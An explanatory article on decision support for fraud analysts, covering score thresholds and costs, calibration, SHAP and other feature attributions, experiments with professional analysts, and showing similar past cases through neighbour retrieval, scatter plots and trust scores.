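# Showing fraud analysts similar past cases: how it works and when similar-looking transactions should be judged dissimilar

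## What does a fraud analyst have to judge when an alert arrives?

Banks and online merchants use machine-learning models to flag payments that may be fraudulent. A flagged transaction sent to an analyst for review is called an alert. Most alerts turn out to be legitimate transactions, so much of the analyst's work is deciding when not to believe the model. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), from Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch bank Rabobank, proposes a tool that shows the analyst a handful of similar past transactions whose outcomes the bank already knows. If nearly all of them were false alarms, the analyst may have reason to doubt the new alert too. But two transactions can look alike in the data even though the model scored them for different reasons, and an analyst who compares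 them may then draw the wrong conclusion.

### From score to decision

Suppose a customer opens an account at an online shop and, two days later, orders a $900 camera for delivery to the card's billing address. Each of these details is a feature. The shop's model combines the features into a score for how likely the order is to be fraudulent.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes two thresholds that a large, unnamed online merchant set in autumn 2019 to sort its orders. The merchant's model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), gave every order a score from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approved orders that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and automatically refused those that scored 617 or more (3.2%). Orders in between went to an analyst.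 Analysts also reviewed some orders outside that band, 6.2% of the data set, because they triggered rules of thumb that the merchant had added on top of the model. About 15% of the reviewed orders were fraudulent.

Suppose the camera scores 560. The analyst sees the score along with the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the rough location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who investigates further and may contact the customer. Escalation nearly always gets the right answer, but it is slow. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the time it takes at ten minutes.

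A missed fraud costs the merchant more than a wrongly declined order. After talking to the merchant's analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the price of the order, since the merchant loses the goods, repays the cardholder, pays a surcharge and risks attracting more fraud. They put the cost of a wrongly declined order at 0.8 times the price, based on an even chance of losing the sale and a one-in-ten chance of losing the customer's future business, which they valued at three times the order. With these weights, and leaving escalation aside, declining makes sense only when the probability of fraud p satisfies 3p > 0.8(1 − p), or p above roughly 21%. The average reviewed order has a 15% probability of fraud, so an analyst who knew nothing else would approve it. Review is therefore useful only when it provides evidence that moves a particular order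 well away from that average.

The institution learns later, at least approximately, whether a transaction was fraudulent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) lists investigations, disputes and chargebacks (reversed card payments) among the sources of this information, which is then used to build the next version of the model. According to *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025), card-monitoring systems also routinely send analysts a random selection of transactions regardless of score, because a model tends to give low scores to new kinds of fraud that were not in its training data.

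### When nobody learns the answer

Anti-money-laundering review looks similar to fraud review in outline. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) describes a process in which a monitoring system raises an alert and a bank officer either dismisses it or reports it to the authorities. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) includes a middle option, in which the bank keeps monitoring the customer.

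What counts as a correct decision is different for the officer. The owner of a stolen card sees the charge and complains, whereas money laundering has no direct victim, and Jensen and Iosifidis note that it can therefore stay hidden for longer. The officer also doesn't have to establish that a crime took place. The US federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money is illicit or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners, leaves investigating the crime to law enforcement and calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment".

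"True positive" therefore means something weaker in money laundering than in card fraud. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) uses the term for any alert that an investigator found suspicious and reported. Jensen and Iosifidis cite an estimate that over 98% of laundering alerts can be false positives. That figure is presumably also based on officers' judgments rather than proven innocence.

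Banks seldom find out whether those judgments were sound. *AMLgentex* (2025) reports that even when a report leads to a conviction, the bank rarely hears about it promptly, if at all. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), traced part of the problem to law enforcement agencies, which largely kept no record of how they used the reports. The Justice Department has since acted on that audit's recommendations. But GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the government had no comprehensive data on how its illicit-finance investigations ended, and GAO's recommendation to develop a way to produce such data was still open in August 2026.

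Secrecy also complicates the judgment. A merchant's senior analyst can ask the customer whether the purchase is genuine. A bank officer may ask about the purpose of a transfer but may not reveal that the bank has filed a report. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* reported on a joint statement of September 2026 in which regulators confirmed that officers may ask this. Because of all this, the "outcome" that a retrieval tool shows for a past laundering alert is often just an earlier officer's opinion.

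### Why the score is weak evidence

The score summarizes the evidence, but an analyst also needs some way to check it. *Instance-level explanations for fraud detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes a team handling insurance fraud whose model gave them a score for each policy but nothing to check it with.

One reason for caution is that fraud is rare. If 200 of 100,000 transactions (0.2%) are fraudulent, a good model that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate transactions will flag 180 frauds and 998 legitimate transactions. About 15% of the 1,178 alerts that reach the analysts will be fraud. If the fraud rate were 2%, the same model would catch 1,800 frauds and raise 980 false alarms, so nearly 65% of alerts would be fraud. The proportion of alerts that are fraud depends as much on the base rate, the share of fraud among all transactions, as on the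 quality of the model, and an analyst cannot tell the base rate from the score.

The merchant's scores are also not calibrated. A model is usually called calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p turn out positive (Liu, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*). Anyone who read a score of 560 out of 1000 as a 56% chance of fraud would be far off, since only about 15% of the reviewed orders were fraudulent.

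Common training practice makes this worse. Because frauds are so few, developers often keep all of them and throw away most of the legitimate examples, a step known as undersampling. The model then learns from a world in which fraud is common, and its probabilities come out too high. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) discusses a correction for this. If s is the model's output and β is the fraction of legitimate examples that the developers kept, the corrected probability is

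p = βs / (βs − s + 1).

If one in a hundred legitimate examples is kept (β = 0.01), an output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1%, and even an output of 0.9 to only about 8%. The same paper shows that for some random forests, the average prediction corrected with this formula still shifts with technical settings of the model that are unrelated to how common fraud is.

Liu measured the damage to calibration on five public data sets, none of them about fraud. Undersampling raised the average calibration error, which is roughly the gap between predicted and observed rates, from 0.052 to 0.186. F1, a standard measure of how well a model detects the rare class, rose slightly, so a team that tracked only detection would have missed the problem. Correcting the scores takes little work. For models trained with synthetic extra examples of the rare class, Liu cut the error from 0.061 to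 0.021 by refitting their outputs against held-out cases with known outcomes. An institution that has not taken this step should not let its analysts treat scores as probabilities.

Recalibration adjusts scores to match past outcomes, but the patterns that separate fraud from legitimate activity shift over time as fraudsters drop methods that stop working. This shift is called concept drift, and monitoring the scores does not reliably reveal it. Suppose an institution knows every transaction and score up to today, and every outcome that has come in, but assumes nothing about the outcomes still to come. Deng proved that its current automatic decisions could then all be right or all be wrong, and everything it can observe would look the same in both cases. Real fraud does not change that drastically, but the proof shows that trusting today's scores always requires some assumption about how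 quickly fraud changes, and that an institution cannot get this assumption from the scores.

Even when a score is well calibrated and the model has not drifted, the analyst still has to judge the individual order. A score of 15% means that about fifteen in a hundred similar orders are fraudulent, but it doesn't identify which ones. The review band consists of the orders that could not be classified as fraudulent or legitimate from the score alone.

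### Explaining a score and judging it

A feature attribution shows the analyst how the model arrived at a transaction's score by listing how much each feature raised or lowered it. The best-known kind uses SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payment is the difference between the transaction's score and the average score.

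If the average score is 200, the calculation for the camera works roughly like this. It starts at 200, reveals the order's three features one at a time, and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which features have already been revealed. For example, the $900 price might add 120 points when the account's age is still unknown, but 310 points once the account is known to be two days old, because the model has learned that expensive purchases from new accounts are especially risky. The three features can be revealed in six sequences. The price comes before the account's age in three of them and after it in the other three, so the SHAP value of the price is the average of 120 and 310, or 215. The other two values are calculated the same way.

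| Feature of the order | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Price of $900 | +215 |
| Account two days old | +170 |
| Delivery to the billing address | −25 |
| Total (score of 560 minus average of 200) | +360 |

The values always add up in this way, whether or not the order is fraudulent. An honest new customer who buys the same camera would produce the same three numbers as a thief. The list shows why the model gave this score, but the analyst still has to judge whether the score is right.

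The answers are sometimes connected. An analyst who sees that the account's age contributed 170 points, and who knows that this customer closed an old account last week and opened a new one, has good reason to discount the score. But the analyst supplied the knowledge about the customer's old account. Without that knowledge, the attribution accurately describes the model's arithmetic and little more, and experiments on whether attributions improve analysts' decisions have given conflicting results. When Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the merchant's analysts, the analysts asked, among other things, for context on how the features the tool highlighted lined up with the organisation's past decisions.

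Case-based reasoning offers this kind of context. This approach to decision support was popular in the 1990s, and its premise, according to Weerts and colleagues, is that similar problems have similar solutions. The institution keeps a case base, a store of past transactions with their outcomes. When an alert arrives, the tool retrieves the k cases closest to it by some chosen measure of distance, called its neighbours. The neighbours come with outcomes, which a feature attribution lacks, so they bear directly on whether the score is right.

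Weerts and colleagues suggest that an alert deserves less trust if many of its neighbours were false positives. What counts as many depends on the base rate. If the case base consists of the merchant's reviewed orders, ten cases picked at random would include eight or nine legitimate ones, so eight legitimate neighbours out of ten should hardly change the analyst's mind about the camera. Four frauds among the ten would be stronger evidence, because a random pick of ten would include four or more only about one time in twenty.

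This gives the analyst evidence of whether a prediction is trustworthy. Weerts and colleagues define a prediction as trustworthy to the extent that it agrees with that of an ideal classifier, one that makes the best possible use of the patterns in the data. Nobody can build such a classifier, so they instead tested whether neighbours help people to process alerts. Even the ideal classifier would make mistakes, because some honest purchases look just like fraudulent ones. A model that flags such a purchase has made a reasonable prediction that happens to be wrong, and the analyst cannot detect the error from past cases.

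## Does showing which features drove the score help analysts?

A feature attribution could give a well-informed analyst a reason to discount a score, and it could also draw attention to something suspicious that the analyst had overlooked. Three studies published between 2019 and 2022 tested whether attributions help people who review alerts, and none found that they reliably improved decisions compared with showing the score alone. Larger studies from 2026 have changed that conclusion very little.

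### Students judging a model's predictions

In 2019, the year they proposed their retrieval tool, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy tested SHAP values on 159 people, most of them students (*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*). The larger of their two experiments involved 102 undergraduates and a model that used five items of census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw only predictions of high income, which stood in for alerts, and had to decide which were correct.

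Each student judged ten predictions twice, first with the person's data and the model's score, and then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% of the time with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but that could mean only that the study was too small. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. The test ruled out a difference of five percentage points, their chosen margin, in either direction. SHAP values didn't make the work feel easier either. Students rated their mental effort at an average of 4.8 on a nine-point scale with SHAP values and 4.7 without.

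A student who has already given an answer may be reluctant to change it, so this design could hide some of the benefit. In the other experiment, 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students, saw all the information at once. They judged predictions, based on thirteen features, about whether Portuguese pupils would reach the pass mark in mathematics. Each participant saw SHAP values for one set of pupils and not for another. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant effect on accuracy or effort, even after accounting for how well the SHAP values matched people's intuitions about which features should matter. But this experiment was far less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of a correct answer with SHAP values ran from about half to more than two and a half times the odds without them, so the experiment could have missed a large effect.

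After the income experiment, the students discussed their results in small groups and wrote 22 reports explaining what they had relied on. They cited the person's data most often and the model's score next. Their reliance on the score worried Weerts and colleagues because raw scores are often badly calibrated. Students took SHAP values that matched their expectations as confirmation that the prediction was right, and they mentally adjusted the score when the values looked odd. For example, one group thought a score was too low because the model had lowered it for a capital gain. Some groups also cited the known outcome of a similar person, even though the experiment gave them no tool for finding one.

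SHAP values did affect what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. Weerts and colleagues found such shifts in participants' answers about five of the fourteen pupils they analysed. Participants who saw SHAP values took more features into account but were not measurably better at spotting the model's mistakes.

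### Professional analysts and a balanced sample

Attributions might be more useful to a professional facing a model with over a hundred features than to a student facing five, which are easy to take in at a glance. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?* at the online merchant described in the previous section. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders that the merchant's model had placed in the review band. The researchers selected the orders so that half were fraudulent.

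The analysts first worked with the transaction data alone, then with the data and the score, and finally with the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had moved the score the most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The lists came from three methods, SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter. LIME creates thousands of altered copies of a transaction and fits a simple model to the scores they receive. TreeInterpreter follows the transaction through each decision tree and records how the prediction changes at every branch.

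| Shown to the analyst | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

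The score made the analysts faster but much less accurate. With the score alone, they barely beat the 50% accuracy that random guessing would give on this sample. Adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. Their samples, 200 orders with the score alone and 300 for each explanation method, were too small to distinguish the gain from luck.

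The three methods also listed different features for the same score. On average, 41% of the features that LIME listed for an order also appeared in the SHAP list, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter. LIME used 34 of the model's 111 features across all its explanations, and one feature appeared in 90% of them. The reasons an analyst sees therefore depend on the choice of explanation method as well as on the model.

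### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, whereas a merchant loses far more by approving a $900 fraud than by declining a $20 order from an honest customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who repeated the merchant experiment with a different design, therefore used a measure they call percent dollar regret. It is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. With the costs given in the previous section, the formula is

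regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate orders).

The 4 in the denominator is the price of the order itself plus three times the price for the customer's expected future business.

Suppose an analyst reviews four orders: a $900 camera, a $600 bicycle and a $500 phone, which are legitimate, and a $200 pair of headphones, which is fraudulent. The legitimate orders total $2,000, so perfect decisions would be worth 4 × $2,000 = $8,000. If the analyst's only mistake is to decline the camera, the loss is 0.8 × $900 = $720, a regret of 9%. If it is to approve the headphones, the loss is 3 × $200 = $600, a regret of 7.5%. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. It would also be 75% if the headphones had cost $900, but the regret from approving them would be about 34%.

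The weights are estimates, so Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated the results with a range of other values. No combination produced a significant difference between any of the conditions.

### A realistic fraud rate and placebo explanations

The same three analysts took part again, with orders they had not seen before. Each condition had 500 orders. This time 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real review queue. The analysts could also now escalate an order instead of approving or declining it. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every escalated order as a correct decision but added ten minutes to the time it took.

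The study also included two placebo conditions, because any explanation might make analysts stop and think, so an improvement could come from the presence of a list rather than its content. In one condition, the list showed features picked at random from those available. In the other, it showed facts irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of the card number, each randomly shown as raising or lowering the score.

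The score alone made analysts faster. Average decision time fell from 79 seconds with just the data to 51 seconds with the score. Most of that drop seems to have come from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%. At ten minutes per escalation, this accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but the fall in regret from 9.5% to 8.9% was not significant. Analysts declined fewer honest customers with the score, but they still caught only about half of the frauds, and missed frauds make up most of the cost.

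Explanations slowed the analysts down again. Decisions took 67 seconds with SHAP, 66 with TreeInterpreter and 58 with LIME, although the LIME slowdown was not significant. Regret was 9.7% with SHAP, 10.0% with TreeInterpreter and 11.6% with LIME. These were all slightly worse than with the score alone, but not significantly. Placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones. Regret was 9.0% and decisions took 56 seconds with random features, compared with 9.7% and 62 seconds with irrelevant ones.

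Accuracy is almost useless as a measure here, because approving every order would be correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Approving everything would also produce a regret of about 13% if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average price, so the analysts' reviews did have some value to the merchant.

Although the analysts' decisions didn't improve, their confidence did. They gave the top confidence rating to 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, which also had the highest regret. The increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME over the score alone were significant. The analysts also felt better informed, rating the information highly for 54% of orders with the score alone and for 60% to 68% with the three real methods.

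In the placebo conditions, which came last, confidence fell back to roughly the level seen with the score alone, so practice alone doesn't explain the earlier rise. The analysts also rated the information in these conditions as worse than when they had only the transaction data, even though all of that data was still on the screen. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

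The three analysts in the 2021 experiment reported the most confidence with LIME, but they rated it significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster. An institution that chose tools by analysts' ratings would therefore have picked or rejected LIME depending on which question it asked. To learn whether explanations improve decisions, an institution has to compare the decisions with known outcomes.

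### Why the two merchant experiments disagree

Explanations did not reliably improve on the score alone in either experiment. Showing the score lowered accuracy by eleven points in the 2021 experiment but raised it by almost six in the 2022 one.

The fraud rate explains part of this. The analysts were used to a queue in which most orders are legitimate, and in 2021 they judged 77% of orders to be legitimate when only half of them were. A habit of approving orders greatly lowers accuracy in a sample like that. With the data alone, the analysts in 2021 caught 35.9% of frauds and correctly approved 84.3% of legitimate orders. At those rates, in a realistic queue where 15% of orders are fraudulent, their accuracy would be 0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × 84.3%, or about 77%, almost exactly what Amarasinghe and colleagues found. The same calculation gives 72% with the score and between 78% and 81% with explanations.

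So the 2021 finding that analysts decide most accurately from the data alone depends on the artificial mix of orders. At the real fraud rate, analysts would have been slightly more accurate with explanations than with the data alone, assuming they behaved the same way.

The recalculation does not remove the harm from the score, because 72% is still below 77%. Chance may account for some of the remaining gap. The 2021 drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues used a lenient threshold of 0.10. By the second round, the analysts also had more experience with the experiment, and they could escalate orders they were unsure about. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

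### What three analysts can and cannot show

The three participants were all the analysts available for this work, so the results describe the merchant's actual team. With so few people, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not give different analysts different tools, so they randomly assigned orders to conditions and used a statistical model to separate the effect of the tool from differences between the analysts. In the version published in 2024, they report that the slowdowns of about 16 seconds for SHAP and 14 for TreeInterpreter remained in this analysis.

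The evidence on decision quality is weaker. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and only 38% to 41% with the three real methods. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop could easily be chance, but it could also be real harm that the experiment was too small to confirm. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not run an equivalence test like the one in the income experiment, so their failure to find a benefit does not prove there is none.

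The fixed order of the conditions is another problem. The analysts always started with the data alone, then got the score, then SHAP and the other explanations, and finally the placebos. The share of orders they approved rose from 72% at the start to 86% at the end. They may have been reacting to what was on the screen, or they may have become more lenient over time.

A sample of three analysts is also too small to show which kinds of analyst benefit. In interviews afterwards, one said they worked faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense. Another checked each explanation carefully and expected to speed up after learning to trust them. The analysts also said they normally get regular feedback on their mistakes, which the experiment did not provide. Analysts might benefit more from attributions after using them for months and learning when they are misleading, and newcomers might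 benefit more than veterans, but neither merchant experiment tested this.

### Larger studies from 2026

A newer experiment from Feedzai and the University of Porto had more participants. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from one data set of real card payments and four others covering credit, home loans, income and maternal health.

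The experiment compared eight ways of calculating Shapley values. The methods differ in how they treat a feature that the calculation has not yet revealed. In the camera example, the calculation needs an expected score for the order before the account's age is revealed. It can use zero, the average age, ages drawn from other transactions, or ages drawn only from transactions that resemble this one. Each choice can produce a different list of contributions for the same score.

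None of the eight versions of the explanation significantly improved accuracy compared with showing no explanation. The estimated effect on confidence was positive for all eight, and three of them, including the version that fills gaps from similar transactions, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. Participants found some versions much clearer than others, but standard technical measures of explanation quality did not predict which ones.

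The accuracy estimates still don't rule out modest effects. For a typical version, the margin of error would allow accuracy to move from 80% to anywhere between about 73% and 85%. The model's own error affected participants' accuracy most. The further the model's score was from the truth, the more likely participants were to get the case wrong too. This may reflect overreliance, which means following a model's prediction when it is wrong, but it could also mean that cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people.

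Some developers now use language models to turn SHAP values into written summaries. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. It cites a survey in which over 90% of non-experts found such summaries convincing, but notes that evaluations have so far focused on the quality of the text rather than its effect on analysts' work. Explanations have already raised confidence without improving decisions, so a summary's ability to convince people is a poor reason to adopt it.

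Evidence from other fields suggests that any benefit is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles in which people classified cases with the help of AI. Predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no AI support, but by only 0.09 over predictions alone. A gain of 0.09 means that an average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had only the predictions. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain over predictions alone was 0.05 and no longer statistically significant.

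Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 standard deviations over predictions alone, and explanations that used examples improved it by 0.07 (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27). The difference between the types was not significant, so the disappointing results for attributions don't by themselves show that similar cases work better.

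## How does a tool find and display similar past cases?

When an alert arrives, the tool that Weerts and colleagues built with Rabobank in 2019 retrieves the k closest past transactions from the case base. It then draws them as points around the alert on a scatter plot, coloured by whether they turned out to be fraudulent or legitimate. The analyst can see how many of the neighbours were frauds and whether those lie closer to the alert than the rest.

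To find similar past cases, the tool needs a distance, a rule that measures how different any two transactions are as a single number, with zero for a perfect match. The rule can compare the transactions' recorded data or how the model arrived at their scores, and this choice largely determines which cases the analyst sees. With any distance, the tool then measures how far each stored case is from the alert, sorts the results and keeps the k closest cases.

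A bank with many millions of stored payments may need a faster method than comparing each alert with every payment. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) describes several, including locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts cases into buckets so that similar ones usually land together. The tool then searches only the buckets that match the alert, so it may occasionally miss a similar case.

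### Drawing many dimensions in two

The online merchant's model used 111 features, so each order is a point in a space of 111 dimensions, while a screen has two. Weerts and colleagues get from one to the other with multidimensional scaling (MDS). As Mueller (2019) explains in *Distance, Similarity, and Multidimensional Scaling*, MDS starts from the distances between pairs of cases and looks for an arrangement of points that reproduces them. It is like drawing a map from a table of distances between cities. The computer places the points, compares each distance on the screen with the original, and moves the points until it has made the total error, or stress, as small as it can. If D is the original distance between two cases and d is their distance on the screen, a simple version is

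stress = sum of (d − D)² over all pairs of cases.

Some error nearly always remains. Suppose the tool retrieves three neighbours, each at a distance of 1 from the alert and from one another. In three dimensions the four points form a pyramid with equal edges, but the six distances cannot all stay equal in a flat drawing. The arrangement with the least stress is a square with sides of about 0.85 and diagonals of about 1.21. The neighbour in the corner opposite the alert therefore looks 41% further away than the other two, although all three are equally similar to the alert. Which neighbour ends up there is arbitrary. *Cluster-based multidimensional scaling embedding tool for data visualization* (2022) notes that such a map is not necessarily exact or unique. Developers can see how bad the distortion is by plotting the on-screen distances against the originals, as the online guide *Multidimensional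 Scaling* recommends.

With ten neighbours there are 55 distances to reproduce, and only ten of them involve the alert. Ordinary MDS gives all 55 equal weight, so it may misplace a neighbour relative to the alert to get the distances among the neighbours right. *Explainable artificial intelligence for breast cancer*, which describes a similar plot for doctors, avoids this with a polar version of MDS that preserves the distances to the new case. *MDSpolar* similarly keeps the length of each data vector exact and approximates only the angles between them. In the example above, a polar layout would put all three neighbours at the correct distance of 1 from the alert but distort the distances among them. In the polar layout with the least stress, the neighbours lie along an arc, with the middle one about 0.72 from each of the others and the outer two about 1.35 apart, when all three distances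 should be 1.

The polar layout seems better suited to fraud review because the analyst mainly needs to know how close each past case is to the alert. However, it shows less accurately whether those cases fall into separate groups.

Neither layout shows which features make two cases similar. *FADEx* (2026) presents a method for identifying these features and applies it to a plot of 569 breast tumours, drawn from 30 measurements with another technique, UMAP. One feature affected the layout in several regions of the plot, while another mattered mainly in the lower part of the malignant group. Two neighbours on opposite sides of an alert may likewise resemble it in different ways, so the analyst also needs to see the transactions themselves. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested several ways of presenting past cases to people and found some benefit from adding information that helps them make the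 comparison.

### Reading the plot

Weerts and colleagues wrote down two ways to turn the neighbours into an estimate of how likely the alert is to be fraud, which they needed for experiments with simulated users. The simpler one is to count. If y is 1 for a neighbour that was fraudulent and 0 for one that was legitimate, the estimate is the plain share of frauds:

estimate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k.

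The other gives closer neighbours more influence, by weighting each one by the inverse of its distance d from the alert:

estimate = (y₁/d₁ + … + yₖ/dₖ) / (1/d₁ + … + 1/dₖ).

Each neighbour's weight is one divided by its distance from the alert, so a neighbour half as far away counts twice as much. A past case identical to the alert is at distance zero and would have infinite weight, so the formula needs an exception. A common one is to count only the identical cases if there are any.

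Suppose the tool finds these five neighbours for the $900 camera:

| Distance from the alert | Outcome | Weight (1/distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Fraud | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | Legitimate | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Legitimate | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | Fraud | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | Legitimate | 1.0 |

The unweighted fraud share is 2/5, or 0.40. The weights add up to 11.5, and the two frauds contribute 6, so the weighted share is 6/11.5, or about 0.52. Both are well above the merchant's 15% base rate and above the roughly 21% at which declining an order starts to save money.

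But five cases are very few. A random pick of five reviewed orders would include two or more frauds about one time in six. Weighting adds no evidence, and it makes the result depend heavily on the nearest case. If the neighbour at 0.2 had been legitimate, the plain share would have dropped to 0.20 and the weighted share to 0.09. One past case recorded with the wrong outcome could therefore change the analyst's decision.

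### Showing only one or two cases

The merchant's analysts spent about a minute on each order, so a display that is quicker to read than a scatter plot has some appeal. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, select one past case to accompany each prediction. They argue that real cases persuade people because nobody doubts that they happened.

A single similar case is weak evidence, even if it is persuasive. Suppose 15% of the orders in the alert's neighbourhood are fraudulent. An analyst who copied the outcome of the nearest order would be wrong whenever the two orders had different outcomes, or 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of the time. Approving every order in the neighbourhood would be wrong 15% of the time. This fits a 1967 result by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart, which Chen and Shah recount, that with plenty of past data the nearest-neighbour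 method's error rate is at most twice the lowest achievable.

A more distant case may be more persuasive than the nearest one. Nugent and Cunningham cite work by Doyle and colleagues, who preferred cases lying between the new case and the model's decision boundary. Suppose the model flags the $900 camera bought from a two-day-old account. A past fraud involving a $600 purchase from a nine-day-old account supports the alert better than one involving a $950 purchase from a one-day-old account, because the cheaper order looked less suspicious and was still fraudulent. Choosing cases this way is sensible when the prediction is correct, but most alerts are false alarms, and a tool that selects the best supporting case will make those more convincing too.

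*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between justifying a prediction and giving neutral support. To justify a prediction, a tool shows the nearest past case with the predicted label. Since an alert is a prediction of fraud, this would put a past fraud next to every alert. For neutral support, the tool hides the prediction and shows the nearest case from each class, here one fraud and one legitimate order. The analyst then decides which one the alert resembles more.

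Liu and colleagues tested the neutral display on crowdworkers who had to tell butterflies from moths. When an ordinary image classifier supplied the distances, participants were right 60.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when they saw a random example of each class. The classifier was 97.5% accurate, but the images it placed close together often didn't look alike to people. When Liu and colleagues also trained the model on human judgments of similarity, participants' accuracy with the neutral display rose to 95.3%.

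Liu and colleagues also tried a deliberately one-sided display, which paired the nearest case from the predicted class with the furthest case from the other class. With distances from the ordinary classifier, this raised people's accuracy from 60.5% to 79.5% by steering them towards the model's answer, which was nearly always right. They advise against using it in practice because it would steer people just as firmly when the model was wrong.

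Even the neutral display has a drawback for fraud review, because it always shows one fraud and one legitimate order, whether frauds make up half of the neighbourhood or a hundredth of it. Liu and colleagues warn that examples chosen this way can distort people's impression of the data as a whole. The neighbour plot preserves the local proportions, which an analyst who knows the base rate can use.

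### Reducing the neighbours to one number

A tool can also leave the past cases off the screen and report only a summary of them. The best-known summary is the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It compares how far a new case is from the class the model predicted and from the nearest other class:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

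A trust score above 1 means that the new case lies closer to the predicted class than to the other class. The model flagged the camera order as fraud. The nearest legitimate order is at a distance of 0.4 and the nearest fraud at 0.2, so the trust score is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.

Before measuring these distances, the method can discard the fraction of cases in each class that are furthest from others in the same class. This keeps a single unusual or mislabeled case from deciding the result. If the filter removed the fraud at 0.2 as an outlier, the nearest remaining fraud would be at 1.0 and the camera's trust score would fall to 0.4. That may be the right correction, but the filter could also remove the first examples of a new kind of fraud, because they too are far from other frauds.

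Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a high trust score means the model probably agrees with the ideal classifier and a low score means it probably disagrees. This matches Weerts and colleagues' definition of a trustworthy prediction and has the same limit, because the ideal classifier also makes mistakes. One of the assumptions is that a case clearly closer to one class than to another is more likely to belong to the closer class. This can fail when fraud is rare. If 85 legitimate orders and 15 frauds were scattered in the same way across a flat surface, the nearest legitimate order would on average be about 2.4 times closer than the nearest fraud, because there are more legitimate orders. A flagged order would then usually get a low trust score, even though its position carried no information about whether it was fraud.

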